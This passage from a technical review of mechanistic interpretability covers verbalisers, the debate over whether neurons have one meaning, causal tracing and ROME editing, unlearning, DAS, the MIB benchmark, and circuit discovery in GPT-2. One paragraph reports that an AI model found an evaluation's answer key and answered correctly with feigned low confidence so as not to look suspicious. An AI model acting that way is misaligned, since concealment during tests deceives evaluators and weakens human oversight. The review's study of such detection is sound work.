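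Other researchers train a model to describe activations in full sentences. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) collected activations from a model that was following an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. They fed these activations to a copy of the model and trained it to answer questions about how the first model would behave. The trained copy, or verbaliser, could then answer questions about new activations, including what hidden instructions the first model had received. In natural language autoencoders, a later variant, a second network has to rebuild the original activation from the description, so a description that leaves out too much scores badly.

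According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), the model came across the answer key during one test. The verbaliser's text described giving the right answer with low confidence to avoid looking suspicious, and the model did answer correctly with low confidence. But a language model that had seen only the transcript might have written the same thing. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li et al., 2025) found that on existing benchmarks, a model without access to the activations could often do as well as a verbaliser. A verbaliser is itself a neural network that nobody fully understands, and it can guess, so its text is a hypothesis that still needs to be tested with an intervention.

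### Do most neurons have one main job?

Researchers developed all these methods because they had concluded that individual neurons were mostly unreadable. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed that conclusion in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on 15 October 2026. He had helped to establish that view as a co-author of the 2020 article *Zoom In*, which presented a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 as a clear case of polysemanticity because it was active for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

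Cammarata now says that this neuron detects a V shape. The Hindustan Times reports that it is also active for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. This description is better supported than one that covers only cats and cars, because it also fits objects that were not part of the original puzzle.

Cammarata explains many other mixtures by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one pattern during training and then branches out to related ones. A neuron in a language model might first respond to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". An observer who saw only the first and last patterns would call the neuron polysemantic. Another neuron was mostly active on "pr" but also on base64 strings and some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the strings, he found "pr" words. According to the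 extracts in *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he therefore thinks it works better to describe what a neuron does to the information passing through it than to look for a noun that names it.

The essay's figures for language models sound like an enormous advance on earlier work, but the three estimates measure different things:

| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
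| Items | All 307,200 neurons | Random sample of 500 neurons | Neuron poles |
| Test | A short explanation by GPT-4 predicts over half the variance in activation | One main meaning | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| Share that passed | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

The 2023 figure comes from an OpenAI project that Cammarata started. GPT-4 read passages where a neuron was active and wrote a short explanation. A second step used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other passages, and the team compared the predictions with the real activations. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that 5,203 of the 307,200 explanations (1.7%) captured more than half of the variance. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that this was the most generous of the 2023 measures.

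A neuron with a single meaning could easily fail that test, because GPT-4 might describe the meaning badly, or describe it well and still mispredict how strongly the neuron activates. A neuron with two unrelated meanings could pass if the explanation mentioned both. For the new estimates, Cammarata used modern AI tools and judged whether each neuron had one main meaning. The rise from 1.7% to 70% on the same model therefore reflects both better tools and an easier question, and nobody has yet published a figure that separates the two effects. Rerunning the 2023 test with a current model writing the explanations would help separate them.

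The Qwen3-32B figure also uses a different unit, because the audit counted the positive and negative ends, or poles, of each neuron separately. Qwen3-32B is an open model from Alibaba with gated feed-forward blocks, in which a neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. About 7% of poles had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. If 90% of poles have one main job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, both poles would have one main job in only about 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9), and those two jobs could still differ. Head Topics notes that the shares also depend on where the audit set its thresholds. According to Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026), the essay calls the audit preliminary and leaves the details of the language-model experiments to a companion paper.

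Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay's definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. A determined observer can find something in common among almost any set of things. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, whose author works at OpenAI and is sympathetic to the essay, unintentionally illustrates this problem. It describes a hypothetical neuron that is active for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, and then suggests that they all come from Italy. Shoes, wine and spectacles also come from Italy, so the label doesn't explain the neuron's activity unless the neuron is active for those too.

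Researchers can also make the opposite mistake, calling a neuron polysemantic because they don't know the single concept it represents. A comment under *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of someone who has never heard of entropy and studies a detector for it. The detector's reading goes up when a system gets warmer, but also when two separate gases mix, so the observer concludes that it must be polysemantic. The test for both mistakes is to write down the description first and then have someone else use it to predict the neuron's activity on new text, including the weak activations that are easy to ignore.

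Even if most neurons pass, that alone would not refute superposition, which is separate from polysemanticity. In GPT-2 XL, each layer has 6,400 neurons that all write to a residual stream with 1,600 entries, so their output directions have to overlap, however clear each neuron's meaning is. Anyone who wants to read the residual stream still has to disentangle those directions, with an SAE or another method.

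Other research from 2026 gives the essay partial support. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons in feed-forward blocks are as sparse a basis for features as SAEs are, and traces circuits directly through the neurons. If that holds up, it removes one reason for training an SAE on those blocks, though a circuit can involve few neurons and each of them can still be hard to name. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) finds that neurons that recur in separately trained models are more numerous and respond more selectively in larger models, which fits Cammarata's view that bigger models learn narrower neurons. But these neurons make up a smaller share of the total in larger models, so the trend can't be extended to neurons in general. The paper also says that most neurons in large models are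 hard to interpret, but it cites the 2023 OpenAI study for this, so it adds no independent evidence against him.

One OpenAI employee wrote that the essay might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. Interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does, and he argues that understanding a model also requires explaining how its neurons work together. A neuron that detects pointed shapes might be harmless alone but contribute to a harmful computation with other neurons, and labeling each neuron would not reveal that.

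## Localization: finding where information or behaviour sits

Localization covers three different searches for something the researcher already knows about. The first looks for the components that matter for an output, such as the heads and layers that make "Paris" likely after "The Eiffel Tower is in". The second looks for the weights that store a fact, such as the tower's location. The third looks for the subspace that holds a variable, such as the few directions in an activation that represent a city's country but not its language.

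Finding where information appears in a model's activations is easy to confuse with finding which weights store it. Activations exist only while the model processes a prompt, whereas the weights remain between prompts. Patching an activation can show where information about Paris passes through the model in one run, but not which weights supplied it.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that uses random noise to corrupt the input. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The noise was about three times as large as the normal variation in embeddings, so the model usually stopped giving the right answer. They then ran the noisy prompt again and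 restored the state from the noise-free run at one token and one layer.

Two differences in the probability P of "Seattle" summarise the result:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Repeating the restoration for every token and layer gives a map of indirect effects. Across 1,000 facts, the average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points, or nearly half. States just before the prediction also had large effects, as expected, since the model has almost finished computing the answer by then.

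Meng and colleagues then tested feed-forward and attention blocks separately. At the last subject token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. When they restored clean states but froze the feed-forward blocks at that token to their corrupted outputs, states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention blocks did not produce this pattern. A clean representation of the Space Needle in a low layer therefore seems to help only if the middle feed-forward blocks can process it.

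They concluded that these blocks take in a representation of the subject and add stored facts about it to the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any given fact.

### Rewriting a fact in the weights

Causal tracing measures activations, so Meng and colleagues tested their claim about storage by editing weights. Their method, rank-one model editing (ROME), treats the second weight matrix W of a feed-forward block as a lookup table, where the key is the block's vector of neuron activations and the value is the vector the block adds to the residual stream.

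To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first averages the neuron activations at the subject's last token over several random lead-ins, which gives a key k. It then searches for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing much else about how it describes the Space Needle. Finally, it changes the matrix. In simplified form, the update is:

W_new = W + (v − W·k)·kᵀ / (kᵀ·k)

Multiplying W_new by k gives exactly v. Any key at right angles to k still returns its old value, because kᵀ times that key is zero. The full formula also accounts for the keys that occur in ordinary text, so that their values change less.

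The researchers inserted 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The edited model preferred the new answer to the old one in nearly every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, it preferred that answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer inserted the facts equally well, but the model then preferred the old answer for similar subjects only 40.4% of the time.

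ROME worked best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, which the researchers took as confirming the tracing results. But an edit works in only one direction. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is in" doesn't affect how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", so a successful edit doesn't show that the model stores the whole fact in one place.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

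The match between tracing and editing was a match between averages. If tracing locates individual facts, a fact that it places in layer 17 should be easier to edit there than a fact that it places in layer 5. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. They traced each fact, restoring five adjacent layers at a time, and then used ROME to replace it with a false one at each of nine layers. They measured success by the probability p of the false answer:

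rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

An edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.90 scores 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90. At layer 6, ROME's default in this model, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The researchers also measured how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor could explain:

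| Factor | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both together | 94.8% |

Once we know which layer is being edited, the tracing result adds almost nothing to predictions of whether the edit will work. Tracing often placed facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet edits in layers 4–9 could change them.

Nearly all the edits succeeded, which weakens this comparison because it left little variation for tracing to predict. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. Much of the 94.7% explained by the choice of layer probably comes from edits failing at the last layer. However, the conclusion also held for other editing methods, where the choice of layer explained much less, and for scores based on rephrased prompts and similar subjects.

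Hase and colleagues also tried tasks that seemed closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The closest task was making the model give the true answer despite noise on the subject. Across all the tasks and methods, tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance. It was most clearly related to editing in the noisy task, which has little practical use.

These results show that tracing a fact to layer 17 is not a reason to edit layer 17. They also weaken the common practice of validating a location by editing there and checking whether the behaviour changes, because the same edit might work just as well elsewhere. The tracing measurements still hold, since restoring those states did bring back the answer. Meng and colleagues' finding that ROME works better at the subject's last token than at other tokens also stands, though nobody in this debate had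 tested it fact by fact.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. That would fit with every block adding to the same residual stream, and with the conjecture that any middle layer could hold any fact. They tested whole layers, using short English statements and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so finer methods of localization might still guide editing.

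### Localization and unlearning

Unlearning is the attempt to remove knowledge, such as somebody's phone number, from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Where the knowledge is stored should matter more for unlearning than for editing, because an edit only has to override the old answer, while unlearning should leave nothing for an attacker to recover.

Early evidence on whether localization helps unlearning was mixed. *To Forget or Not?* (2024) reported that localization improved unlearning because it let the method freeze parameters that supported knowledge worth keeping. But Lee and co-workers (2025) found that the success of unlearning did not depend on targeting the parameters that localization methods picked out. It was hard to tell whether localization was useless or the methods had picked the wrong parameters, because nobody knew where the knowledge was.

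Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, got around this by choosing where to store the information. They continued training open models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of 1,200 invented people, divided into six groups. Text about each group could change only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Existing unlearning methods seemed to remove the details, judging by the models' answers, but they were highly imprecise about which weights they changed, and attacks could bring the details back. A simple gradient-based method that was given the true location erased the details more thoroughly and resisted the attacks better than the leading methods.

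Localization can therefore help if it finds the right location, but current methods mostly don't. The experiment also made the problem easier than usual by storing what the model should forget and what it should keep in separate weights. In an ordinary model the two may overlap. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the unlearning algorithms fixed and varied only the model. With all three algorithms, models with less overlap between their representations lost less of the knowledge they were meant to keep. Knowing the right location is therefore probably not enough if the model uses the same structure for something else.

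Another option is to create the separation during training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) trained a model to confine unwanted knowledge to designated parameters, then measured how much further training was needed to recover it. Recovery took 350 steps, the same as for a model trained on data with that knowledge filtered out, but only 50 for a model treated with a standard unlearning method. The model fit general text somewhat worse than the models trained on filtered data.

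### Finding the subspace that holds a variable

Localizing information to a layer or token may still be too coarse. An activation after "Paris" may represent the country, the continent and the language at once, and patching the whole vector replaces all three. Geiger and co-workers' distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the directions that represent one of them.

The researcher first writes down an algorithm that the model might be following. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses two-digit addition as an example. For 17 + 25, the units add to 12, so the algorithm carries a 1 and returns 42. For 30 + 47, it carries nothing. If the algorithm used the carry from 30 + 47 when adding 17 + 25, it would return 32. If certain directions in the network hold the carry, copying only their values from the model's run on the second sum into its run on the first should also change the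 model's answer from 42 to 32.

With a single direction r of length 1, the swap between a base activation b and a source activation s is:

new activation = b + (r·s − r·b)·r

Suppose the base activation is b = (3, 1), the source activation is s = (1, 5) and the direction is r = (0.6, 0.8). The base has a component of 2.6 along r and the source has 4.6, so the method adds 2r to the base and gets (4.2, 2.6). This new activation has the source's component along r, 4.6, and keeps the base's component of 1.8 along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6).

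DAS starts from random directions and adjusts them until as many swaps as possible produce the answer the algorithm predicts. The network's weights stay fixed. Unlike a probe's direction, DAS directions have to change the output, which makes them better evidence that the model uses the variable. But the search can also find directions that just happen to produce the right changes, so the swaps need testing on new prompts.

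### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers long tested each localization method on tasks they chose themselves, which made the methods hard to compare. Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to standardise prompts, models and scoring. It has one track for finding important components and connections, and another for finding variables.

The first track ranks parts of the network and builds reduced networks of several sizes, keeping only the top-ranked parts and patching the rest with activations from a different prompt. Its distance score measures how far the reduced network's preference for the right answer departs from the full model's, so 0 is best. Its performance score is higher when the kept parts make the right answer more likely.

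The best method overall was a form of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection instead of patching them one by one. This version averages the gradients over several steps between the two prompts. It was tested on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". On GPT-2 small, it had a distance score of 0.03, compared with 0.75 for a random ranking. Exact patching of every connection did slightly better on GPT-2 small (0.02) but much worse on Qwen-2.5 (0.49 against 0.02), perhaps partly because it is so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples.

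DAS led the second track on most tasks. For Llama-3.1 8B, the share of swaps that produced the predicted answer, averaged over layers, was:

| What the method swaps | Country of a city | Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | Carry in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 47% | 46% | 35% |
| Selected SAE features | 50% | 58% | 38% |
| Selected entries of the activation | 53% | 66% | 47% |
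| Directions learned by DAS | 58% | 77% | 54% |

DAS had an advantage because it was the only method that could fit its directions to the variable. More surprisingly, SAE features did worse than the raw entries of the activation.

The low scores for addition may mean that the methods failed or that the model has no carry variable to find. The second explanation is plausible because Claude uses two parallel paths to add 36 and 59.

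*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a later round with entries from four teams. In the first track, averaging the rankings of several methods gave the best performance scores, and dropping connections whose effect changed sign between samples gave especially good distance scores. In the second track, one team added non-linear steps to DAS and raised the country result for Llama from 58% to 70%.

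That gain is hard to interpret. Sutter and co-workers, whom Arad and colleagues cite, found that sufficiently flexible non-linear methods can locate almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't have. A simpler, less flexible version also reached 70%, which is somewhat reassuring. A better check would be to run both methods on a network with random weights, where any success would have to come from the method.

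### When other components compensate

Ranking components by ablation assumes that the rest of the network behaves as before, which isn't true when there are backup heads. Suppose head A adds 3 to the logit difference between the right and wrong answers, and head B adds nothing unless A is ablated. If B then replaces 70% of A's contribution, as in the case Heimersheim and Nanda cite, ablating A lowers the difference by only 0.9, so A would rank below a head that adds 1 and has no backup.

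Researchers can detect this in three ways. Because components add to the residual stream, they can calculate A's direct contribution of 3 and compare it with the measured drop of 0.9. They can also freeze the later heads at their normal outputs during the ablation, which prevents B from compensating, so the measured drop is the full 3. Finally, they can ablate A and B together. Ablating each alone causes drops of 0.9 and 0, but ablating both causes a drop of 3, which shows that the two are redundant.

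Testing every combination is impossible in a large model, so most methods score one component or connection at a time. Mueller and colleagues suggest that scoring them separately is one reason exact patching didn't always perform best. But a method in their benchmark that considers many connections at once didn't perform best either, so allowing for interactions doesn't automatically give a better ranking.

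### Results that depend on the corruption and the metric

The choice of corrupted prompt can change the map. Meng and colleagues report that their map holds under different noise settings, but when Zhang and Nanda swapped subjects instead of adding noise, the peak in the middle feed-forward blocks was hardly noticeable. The conclusion about middle layers is therefore less secure than it appears from the original map.

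Even two sensible swaps can test different things. In the sentence about the apple, exchanging the roles of Mary and John tests how the model chooses between them. Replacing one with a random name tests how the model prefers Mary to a name that isn't in the original sentence, and may pick out different heads.

The method used to ablate the rest of the network also matters. On GPT-2 small, attribution patching produced rankings with a distance score of 0.03 when it used activations from another prompt and 0.29 when it used average activations. Part of that gap arises because the benchmark evaluates every ranking with activations from another prompt.

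The choice of metric can also hide components. In an example from Hase and colleagues, noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Restoring a component that works against "Seattle" could then lower the probability by at most 0.001, so a map based on probability would barely show that component. The logit difference has no lower bound, so it can still fall measurably when the component is restored.

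Leaving out such components improves MIB's performance score but worsens its distance score. The performance score improves because the reduced network can then favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does. The best entry for GPT-2 small in the later round scored 2.43 on this score, where 1 would match the full model on average. The distance score is more relevant for a researcher who wants to explain what the model does, including its mistakes.

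### From a list of heads to a circuit

In the task with Mary and John, earlier research on GPT-2 small had found four attention heads that make the repeated name, John, less likely as the answer. Mueller and colleagues then separated two signals in these heads, John's position and his name. If each head can carry only one signal, the best fit puts the position in three heads and the name in the fourth. Matching the signals to directions within the heads gives a better fit still. Both findings are localization results, but the second is more precise.

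This localization result would become an account of a circuit if the researchers also showed which earlier components supply the information that John has appeared twice, and which later ones use the four heads' output to produce "Mary". To test that account, they would have to intervene on the connections between components as well as on the heads.

MIB's first track falls between localization and circuit analysis. Ranking whole heads is localization, while finding a set of connections that reproduces the behaviour supports a claim about a circuit. That claim is incomplete because a connection's score doesn't measure what information passes along it, but it may be enough for an engineer who only wants to know where to intervene.

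## Circuits: explaining how parts work together

Researchers describe a circuit by first representing the model as a graph. The nodes are components, such as attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and an edge joins two nodes if the later one reads what the earlier one wrote to the residual stream. Every component reads the sum of all earlier outputs, so even GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, has about 32,000 edges. A circuit is a subgraph that carries out one behaviour, and a full explanation also covers what each of its nodes does.

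### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, proposed three tests for a circuit. To run a circuit C alone, they mean-ablated every node outside it, using averages over similar sentences. F(C) is the average logit difference between the right and wrong answers when only the circuit is running, and F(M) is the same quantity for the full model. C∖K is the circuit with a set of nodes K also ablated.

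- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)| is small for every set K of nodes in C.
- Minimality: for every node v in C, there is some set K for which |F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K and v))| is large.

Suppose a model has two identical paths, A and B, and gets a logit difference of 4 if at least one of them works and 0 if neither does. A circuit that contains only A is perfectly faithful, since it also scores 4. But ablating A leaves the model at 4, because B still works, and the circuit at 0, so the circuit is incomplete. A circuit with both paths is complete. Ablating A alone doesn't change its score, which might suggest that A is unnecessary, so the minimality test lets the researcher ablate B first. Ablating A then lowers the score from 4 to 0.

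### How GPT-2 small picks "Mary"

Wang and colleagues applied these tests to a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. A simple algorithm would be enough: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. The researchers claim that the model does roughly this, using seven classes of attention heads:

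| Class | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | The token after the first "John" | Record that the token before was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and record its position |
| Induction heads | The second "John" | Attend to the token after the first "John" and supply the same information |
| S-inhibition heads | The last token | Read from the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
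| Name mover heads | The last token | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | The last token | Attend to the same name and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover heads | The last token | Take over if someone ablates the name movers |

The researchers worked backwards from the model's output using path patching. Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for every later component that uses it, whereas path patching changes it only along chosen routes. A route might run from one head directly to the model's output, or to another head's query, the vector that helps determine where that other head attends. A large drop in the logit difference shows that the patched connection matters.

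The researchers found three name movers by patching the routes to the output. To check that these heads copy names in general, they calculated what each would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five most promoted tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Wang and colleagues then patched the routes to the name movers' queries and found four S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John). Mueller and colleagues later separated John's position from his name in these heads. The position information comes from the duplicate token and induction heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from sentences with an altered position signal, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. It fell less than 8%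 as much when the outputs came from sentences with other names in the same positions. At this stage, the circuit mostly passes on where the repeated name was, with little information about which name it was.

### How well the circuit does on its own tests

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%. The paper gives the share as 1.1% because it counts each head once for every token position.

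Running alone, the circuit reached a logit difference of about 3.10, or 87% of the full model's. Every head passed the minimality test, though some only barely, with an effect of about 1% of the full logit difference. Completeness was harder to establish. When the researchers ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. After they added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, ablating random sets of heads or whole classes affected the circuit and the model about equally. But a search for the worst sets found gaps between the two of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's logit difference. Those sets mixed heads from several classes, and the paper does not explain them.

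A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model, while the 26-head circuit came within 0.46. The simpler circuit therefore scored better on faithfulness, even though random ablations easily showed that it was incomplete.

The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name occurs twice, mentioning Mary a second time should cause errors. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, this happened 0.4% of the time. The researchers concede that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

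The account leaves out the feed-forward blocks, which stayed intact throughout. Ablating any single block after the first did little harm, but ablating all the later blocks together destroyed the behaviour. So the blocks do something essential that the account doesn't explain.

### Searching for circuits automatically

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the slowest part of this work, finding the edges. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts at the output and moves back towards the input. At each node, it replaces one incoming edge's activation with the activation from a corrupted prompt and measures how far the model's predictions move from the original ones. The measure is the KL divergence D, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical. ACDC removes the edge for good if

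D(without the edge) − D(with the edge) < τ

where τ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

One test used sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. ACDC doesn't identify what the edges do, so a person still has to interpret them. On two tiny transformers built to run a known algorithm, it did poorly when it replaced activations with ones from corrupted prompts, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

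Another problem is that when two edges carry the same signal and one is enough, the order in which ACDC tests them decides which one appears in the circuit. ACDC removes the first because the second makes up for the loss, and then has to keep the second.

ACDC is also slow, since every edge needs its own run of the model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, score each edge by

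score = (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

Here e is the activation passed along the edge, and L is a measure such as the logit difference. The gradient ∂L/∂e, taken at the clean activation, is the rate at which L changes with e. Two forward passes give the clean and corrupted activations, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every edge. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

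The formula assumes that L changes along a straight line. Suppose e is a single number, L = 10e − e², and patching moves e from 0 to 4. The true change in L is 40 − 16 = 24. The gradient is 10 − 2e, which is 10 at the clean value, so the formula estimates 4 × 10 = 40. A refinement that *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) credits to Hanna and co-workers averages the gradient over several points between the clean and patched values. At 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the gradients are 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Their average is 6, so the estimate becomes 4 × 6 = 24, which is correct.

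Errors like this were common in practice. In a four-layer model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that the scores explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects and were about twice as large as those effects. Attribution patching still recovered hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, perhaps because it keeps the top-scoring edges, so the scores only need to rank the important edges high. But Syed and colleagues point out that the hand-found circuits were themselves imperfect, so agreement with them is limited evidence that a method works. In the Python task, running attribution patching first and then ACDC on the remaining edges worked better than attribution patching alone.

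If L is the KL divergence, every score is zero, because the divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed and its gradient there is zero.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A whole head or feed-forward block is a coarse node because it may do several unrelated things, so researchers would prefer graphs whose nodes are features. Sparse autoencoders can supply features before and after a feed-forward block, but the block still mixes them nonlinearly. A transcoder replaces the block and is trained to predict the block's output from its input, using a large dictionary of features, few of which are active at once. Each feature has one vector that determines what it reads from the residual stream and another that determines what it writes to it.

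Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder on an 18-layer language model. Each transcoder feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. A feature that influences many layers can then be a single node, whereas a separate transcoder for each layer might need a chain of near-copies.

Swapping in the transcoder gives the replacement model, which only approximates the original. For a particular prompt, the researchers make it match by adding back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as "error nodes". They also hold the attention patterns and the layer normalisation at the values from the original run. With those fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another at the same token position is a simple product:

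effect of s on t = activation of s × (write vector of s · read vector of t)

If feature s has an activation of 3 and the two vectors have a dot product of 0.5, s adds 1.5 to the input of t. When the features are at different positions, the signal also passes through attention heads, which multiply it by fixed amounts. The arrows in an attribution graph, such as the one for the Dallas prompt, represent these effects. Besides features, the graph's nodes include input tokens, error nodes and possible outputs.

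The error nodes keep the arithmetic exact, but nobody knows what they represent, so a graph that depends heavily on them explains little. Ameisen and colleagues also find the graphs hard to read when a feature prevents an output.

Holding the attention patterns fixed also prevents the graphs from explaining where heads attend, which is most of what needs explaining in the sentence about the store. A graph for that sentence could show the name movers carrying "Mary" to the last position, but it would miss the S-inhibition heads' main effect, which is to change where the name movers attend.

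### Models trained to have small circuits

Researchers can also train a model that is easier to take apart, which Barez and colleagues class as interpretability by design. Gao and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, trained small transformers in which most weights had to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then pruned the models to the parts needed for simple tasks, such as closing a Python string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task was small enough to follow by eye. One part detects that a token is a quotation mark, another classifies it as single or double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

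Sparser weights made circuits easier to read but the models less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A circuit in a sparse model also doesn't explain an ordinary model unless both compute the answer in the same way, and the researchers had only preliminary results on whether they do.

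### Many circuits for one behaviour

All this research assumes that a behaviour has only one circuit behind it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

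The researchers ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logical operation that fitted its activations. They found 45,543 such readings in total, an average of about 536 per circuit. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons whose values could represent an algorithm's intermediate steps. Swapping those values between inputs had exactly the predicted effect in 159 places, and both algorithms fitted.

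Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations found by the first method from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. However, these are toy networks, and the test for circuits was easy to pass because XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from some added noise).

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2. They trained a mask to select edges for the task with Mary and John, then trained a second with a penalty for reusing edges from the first. They set the edges a mask did not select to zero, which is harsher than replacing them with averages.

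| | First circuit | Second circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the full model without these edges | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appeared in either. Two random selections of these sizes would share about 46. In 20 runs with the penalty, only 11 of the 7,382 edges that appeared at least once appeared every time. Without the penalty, when the runs differed only in their random starting points, 20 of 6,560 did. So the penalty doesn't cause most of the variation.

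Older search methods were unstable too. ACDC found a different circuit when it tested heads in a different order, as expected from the problem with redundant edges. Attribution patching gave different circuits when only the names in the sentences changed.

Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms are active at the same time in the normal model. The last row of the table makes this doubtful. Removing the first circuit leaves over 90% of the second in place, along with the rest of the model, yet accuracy drops to about chance. If the second circuit were an independent mechanism, the model should still have been able to do the task. Perhaps the 96 shared edges are essential, or perhaps the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

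The smallest circuit they found suggests that the second possibility is real. It has three edges, which run from the input to the first feed-forward block, from there to the values of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. It gets 86.7% of the sentences right. Wang and colleagues had classed this head as a negative name mover, which in the full model attends mainly to "Mary" and lowers its logit. In the three-edge circuit, the head receives nothing that could direct its attention, so it probably attends to all positions about equally and lowers the logit of every name in the sentence. "John" occurs twice, so its logit falls further than that of "Mary". If so, the circuit gets the right answer by counting names, a different method from the one Wang and colleagues described.

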